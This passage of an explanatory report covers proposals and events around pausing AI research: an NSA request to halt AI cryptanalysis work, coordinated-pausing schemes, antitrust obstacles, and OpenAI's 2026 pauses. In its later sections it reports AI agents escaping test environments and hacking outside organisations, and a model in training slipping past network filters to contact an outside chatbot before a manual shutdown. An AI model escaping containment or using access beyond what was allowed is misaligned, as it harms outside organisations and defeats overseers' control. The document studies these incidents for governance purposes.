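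Goldwasser's first reason is that people trust a cipher because many capable researchers have tried to break it and failed. There is usually no proof that a cipher is secure, so the lack of a successful attack is reassuring only if people have been trying to find one. Her second reason is that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. If American researchers stop, an adversary may find the same weakness, and defenders will learn of it later than they could have. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers without such an interest have long made the same arguments.

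The companies cited her in their joint statement, which is odd if they had already stopped at the government's request. They may disagree with a request they are following, or regard it as narrower than the slowdown she opposes. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry figures and independent experts have told the government that research controls would damage national security. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, states the objection more bluntly in the headline "No way to maintain a monopoly over math".

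According to VandeHei, some in the intelligence agencies fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A better attack is worth stealing even if the company that developed it never publishes it, and the companies largely police their own security. As long as most systems still use the old algorithms, a thief could use the attack immediately, while defenders would need years to respond. Confining the work to a small team leaves fewer people and computers to steal it from.

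Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case because of the government's strong interest in it, and that officials were right to claim decisions about "who sees what when". A day earlier, however, OpenAI's joint statement had quoted Goldwasser arguing against slowing research.

The history of cryptography gives conflicting evidence about how long secrecy would last. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a system equivalent to RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but the MIT group invented it independently only four years after Cocks. In 1974 IBM researchers working on an American standard cipher discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics did not publish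 it until about 1990.

The recent discoveries look more like the first case. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so such findings are unlikely to stay secret for sixteen years. The attack on HAWK cost about as much as a junior researcher's annual salary. The two companies' models learned from much the same published mathematics, so their success is not entirely independent evidence, but a foreign company's models would have learned from it too.

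The argument also depends on which algorithms the researchers attack. The government has already told everyone to abandon RSA and elliptic curves, so an even better attack on them would give defenders little new reason to act but could greatly help a thief. Officials therefore have a good case for restricting that work, but a much weaker one for restricting attacks on the post-quantum standards meant to replace those algorithms. It is better to find any hidden flaw in the new standards before hospitals, banks and armies have spent years installing them. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of the Cryptography Incident Review Group made this point when he called for considerable resources to go into attacking today's assumptions. No public information shows whether the NSA's request distinguished between the two kinds of work.

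### Steering research in secret

The 1981 scheme was weak, but its terms were public. Authors knew what the NSA wanted to see, how to appeal, and that they could refuse. No comparable terms are public for the 2026 request, so nobody outside the discussions knows exactly which work it covers, whether a company may appeal, or what finding or date would end the pause.

A company may also find such a request hard to refuse. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, and that the arrangement in some ways resembles "a secret regulatory regime". If this is right, the agency asking for a voluntary pause also influences whether the company can sell its next product. VandeHei still considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

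The NSA is now considering rules that would go further. According to Reuters' sources, people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant finding first. The government often requires clearances for contractors who handle its secrets, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs, but eventually failed.

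A first look would help an agency warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but it would also help an agency read other people's messages before they changed their codes. Cryptographers have reason to worry about the second use. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the NSA had built in a way to predict its output. In the present case, the NSA has publicly urged people to replace the weak systems, which counts against the suspicion that it wants to keep them in use. But outsiders cannot tell how long the NSA knew of the weaknesses before it urged people to act, because the companies are withholding the dates.

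Secrecy had advantages at first. By VandeHei's account, the conversations stayed private for months, which avoided drawing attackers' attention before officials had advice to give. Asking privately was also practical because only a few companies have the most capable models. In 1981, by contrast, the NSA had to persuade authors one at a time, at universities across the country.

The companies can also extend a restriction to people who never received the request. The new safeguards may block a cryptographer who relies on a commercial model to test a cipher, since an honest researcher and an attacker would ask the model for much the same thing. The restriction will affect academics who use these companies' products, but not a foreign government with its own capable model. Giving verified cryptographers access would reduce the damage, though the companies and the government would decide who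 qualifies.

Once the story leaked, secrecy made it harder for people to judge how worried to be. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply after the December announcement, and the public had to piece together the government's position from anonymous remarks and a partial denial. The NSA could have avoided some of this without revealing any mathematics. After issuing its warning on 2 December, it could have said whether it had asked for a pause and, if so, which kinds of research the pause covered and when the agency would review it.

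## Pausing AI research across organisations

According to news reports, the NSA asked a few AI companies to halt one kind of research. Under other proposals, all the leading AI developers would stop a wider range of work whenever one of them found a danger. Many leaders of these companies now say they want to slow down. OpenAI paused its most advanced training twice in 2026, but it did so alone. A developer that stops alone falls behind its rivals, but agreeing with them to stop may break competition law.

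### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules.

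More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, eventually signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk founded xAI in March, and it released its first model in November.

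No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, but this is poor evidence of compliance, because large models take many months to build and outsiders could not see what anyone was training. Most of the signatories in 2023 did not run the laboratories they wanted to stop, whereas the biologists who wrote the Berg letter in 1974 had asked for a pause in their own experiments.

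### From a failed test to resumption

That September, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a discovery should trigger a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted all leading developers to stop certain work each time one of them found a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons or finding security flaws.
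2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause the same kinds of work.
4. The first developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. The others strengthen their own safeguards where necessary.
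5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which could involve harder and more varied tests than the ones that triggered the pause.

A developer can restrict access to a released model only if it has kept the weights private, so the scheme requires participants not to publish the weights of their most advanced models. Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether developers should stop doing related research in addition to no longer publishing it.

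The scheme would interrupt less work than a general moratorium, and it gives people something specific to do during the pause. But Alaga and Schuett did not define how dangerous a capability has to be, or how similar a model must be for the pause to cover it. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but people who agree with that could still disagree about whether any particular capability is dangerous enough.

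This vagueness could stop developers from cooperating at all. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When they did not know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

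| Version | Who tests the models | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Results become public | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
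| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They considered voluntary pausing the easiest version to adopt and the least desirable, since one developer that ignores public pressure may be enough to cause severe harm. A contract is stronger, but a company could break it and pay the penalty. They thought a mutual auditor balanced what would help society with what companies might accept. The auditor would run the same tests on every developer, and its access to the models would let it check, at least partly, whether developers had paused.

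Such an auditor would make decisions worth billions of dollars to the companies. A careless auditor could also add to the danger, because some tests try to bring out harmful behaviour, much as gain-of-function experiments do. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that only one organisation, ARC Evals (now METR), could do the job. Anthropic was able to redact METR's report on it, but a mutual auditor would need to be free to warn Anthropic's competitors.

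### An example with three developers

Suppose that developers A, B and C have similar models, and A's model fails a test. To use invented figures, each week a developer that continues its research takes business worth 5 from every rival that has paused. It also creates an accident risk that costs all three developers, itself included, an average of 4 each.

| Number that continue | Weekly result for each that continues | Weekly result for each that pauses |
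|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +6 | −9 |
| 2 | −3 | −18 |
| 3 | −12 | – |

All three developers do better if everyone pauses than if everyone continues. But each developer does better by 6 if it continues than if it pauses, whatever the others do. If A and B pause, C gains 6 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If A and B continue, C loses 12 by continuing and 18 by pausing.

A also has a reason to hide the failed test. It loses 18 a week if it pauses alone, but only 12 if it hides the result and everyone continues. It would lose nothing if its report reliably led to a joint pause, so a coordinated scheme could make developers more willing to report what they find.

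Notifying B and C helps if they had underestimated the danger. Continuing is worth 10 to a developer in business, so it will stop on its own initiative only if it learns that its expected loss from its own work is greater than 10. If the expected loss is 4, B and C will continue, and they will also know that the capability is within reach.

Verification changes the incentives even if the danger stays the same. If developers can check on one another, each can pause for as long as the others do and resume if somebody cheats. In a twelve-week pause, a developer that cheats from the start gains 6 a week until the others notice, then loses 12 a week once everyone has resumed. It comes out ahead only if nobody notices for more than eight weeks. The threat of others resuming becomes a weaker deterrent as a known end date approaches, because a developer that cheats then has little left to lose. This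 is one reason to end a pause when a safety condition is met, rather than on a fixed date.

Developers could also put money at stake. Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and public agencies would record in advance what they would do in specific emergencies, possibly backed by bonds that they forfeit if they fail to act. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 30 to stop a developer from cheating if it had a one in five chance of being caught each week. With a nine in ten chance, a penalty of 7 would be enough.

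Some existing commitments depend on what other developers do, but in a less helpful way. Mengesha points out that Anthropic has left itself room to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without comparable safeguards.

### The competition-law problem

By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry accepted that they faced a problem like the one in the example. That July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary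 but that no laboratory could risk going first.

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI.

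The lawsuit relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down, which they say gives subscribers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

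The plaintiffs took nearly all their evidence from public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes the sequence of events they rely on. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow government waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue from this sequence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky and went ahead anyway.

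A safety motive may not be much of a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The court held that nobody can justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. But American courts often accept shared safety standards, so a short pause after a failed test would probably be easier to defend than a general agreement to slow down.

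Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not experts in competition law, suggest that companies could avoid breaking it by each signing a separate agreement with a third party. These agreements would still carry legal risk, because courts have sometimes treated competitors that dealt with the same intermediary as members of one conspiracy, as they did when Apple and several publishers coordinated e-book prices.

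Congress could grant an exemption, but the companies have little support for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, according to Huamani. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning it. Some European biologists had the same suspicion in 1974, when the Americans who asked for a pause were ahead.

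A developer can still publish a warning and let others decide for themselves how to respond. The law therefore favours voluntary pausing, the option Alaga and Schuett liked least, unless governments require something stronger.

### OpenAI pauses alone

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were voluntary. In July, AI agents it was testing escaped from a secure environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that OpenAI's own safety policy requires it to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

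OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that immediately after the attack, the company stopped running its advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored that work one piece at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards.

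The conditions for resuming were fairly specific for security but much looser for the model's behaviour. Work involving Astra had to move to more isolated systems with stricter monitoring. If the monitors reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm or were expected to stop the activity. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. Before the largest run could start, OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much.

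The new procedure soon failed in part. On 20 September a model in training, which was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later.

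OpenAI then paused all training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), work would resume only after OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and done further adversarial testing. OpenAI abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one from scratch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Advanced training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

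OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. This is good evidence that the extra testing was worthwhile, though OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results itself.

OpenAI did not publicly ask any other lab to stop during either pause, and none announced that it had stopped in response. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The reported halt at Anthropic and Google that autumn concerned only cryptography and followed a government request.

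Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the other developers would have paused similar work until they had checked their own safeguards. They had reason to check, because Anthropic's agents had also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. OpenAI did follow several of the scheme's other steps when it stopped work on the dangerous models, investigated the failures and set conditions for resuming. The scheme relies on tests to find a danger before it causes an incident, but a real escape triggered the second pause. Alaga and Schuett also thought a third party should probably oversee the investigation.

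OpenAI treated release as a separate decision. Just before it announced the September pause, it withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. If every developer had to do this, outsiders could at least compare the documents.

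### Asking staff to stop

Researchers can stop work even if their employers will not. Under a proposal from May 2026, staff at AI laboratories would sign a pledge to stop work only if enough others do the same, so that nobody has to give up their job for a protest that changes nothing.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and 300 of them would stop work if at least 299 colleagues joined them. If each waits for the others, nobody stops. A pledge that takes effect at 300 signatures lets all of them act together. But if the organisers set the threshold at 400, nobody stops, and if they set it at 50, the laboratory may replace the people who stop. The organisers have to set the threshold before they can ask people to sign, so they have to guess how many would.

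The pledge also needs signatures from employees at several companies. If all 300 signatories worked for the most careful laboratory, the pledge would slow that laboratory and help its competitors, so it would make sense to require a minimum number at each company. The July statement suggests that many employees are worried, but its 1,200 signatories asked the government to act and did not promise to stop work themselves.

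A pledge among employees also has a legal advantage, because American competition law largely exempts strikes and other joint action by workers. However, a court might question whether stopping work over AI risk counts as a labour dispute. The pledge would lose this protection if companies organised it.

In October 2026, Bengio made a more direct appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging staff who care about safety to resign without waiting for a minimum number of others to join them.

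One objection to worried employees leaving is that the laboratories would lose the people most likely to notice a danger. OpenAI's monitoring depends on staff who respond to alerts, and in September a person had to stop the escaped model's training run. If only worried employees leave, more optimistic colleagues will decide whether the next warning is serious. This would make the unilateralist's curse worse, because a laboratory that can act alone would have fewer cautious people judging the risks.

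People who favour leaving can reply that safety staff may also help a company to recruit, reassure the public and keep building. After leaving, they can criticise the company freely or work for an organisation such as Bengio's LawZero. Both arguments are plausible, and the better choice probably depends on the job. An employee who can halt a dangerous training run has more reason to stay than one whose research could continue at a university. Nobody appears to have measured whether resignations have slowed any laboratory.

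### Restricting research by treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once invited outsiders to work on its technical problems, now wants governments to forbid some AI research. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track the specialised chips they require, and check how the chips' owners use them.

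The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, which probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the draft's limit is around twenty times lower. People could continue to use existing AI systems that the draft treats as safe.

A limit on computing power restricts AI capabilities less as researchers find more efficient methods. If efficiency doubled every year, after five years a training run at the limit could achieve what had originally required 3.2 × 10^25 operations, more than were used to train GPT-4. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

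The ban on research is the most difficult part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and look for large data centres, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Research on making models cheaper to run could also make them cheaper to train, so the ban might affect people with no interest in superintelligence. It could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States, as the Justice Department's 1978 advice on cryptography suggests. A ban on certain experiments might be easier to defend than a ban on publishing.

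The treaty proposal acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. That September, Donald Trump had rejected calls for stricter AI regulation. Amodei has proposed less drastic laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles from an essay that Amodei published in November. They include outside evaluators with access similar to employees', and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. A legal speed limit would bind every company in a country even if competitors had not agreed to one.

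### Would a pause make AI less safe?

The most common objection to a pause is that less careful developers would overtake the careful ones who stopped. Earlier in 2026, Amodei had argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. His September essay still reflects that concern, since it proposes slowing progress rather than stopping it.

If the participants are six months ahead of everyone else, they will still lead after a two-month pause but not after a year-long one. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than a month in total. A long pause needs to include every developer that could catch up, which is why the draft treaty relies on the United States and China acting together. Nobody has seriously tried to negotiate such an agreement, so critics who doubt that it is possible also have little basis for their confidence.

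Another objection is that progress would be faster after a pause. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and developers stop training large models for a year while chip factories keep working. The first run after the pause could then be twice as large as the last one before it, with no model of intermediate size to learn from. A dangerous model would arrive no earlier than without the pause, but people would have less warning of what it could do.

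Developers can reduce this problem by resuming in stages. In August, OpenAI restarted smaller training runs and used them to check its safeguards while it kept the largest one paused. Staged resumption is harder to maintain among competitors, because the first to skip a stage gains the most. A joint pause would therefore need rules for the weeks after it ends, and somebody able to check that every developer follows them.
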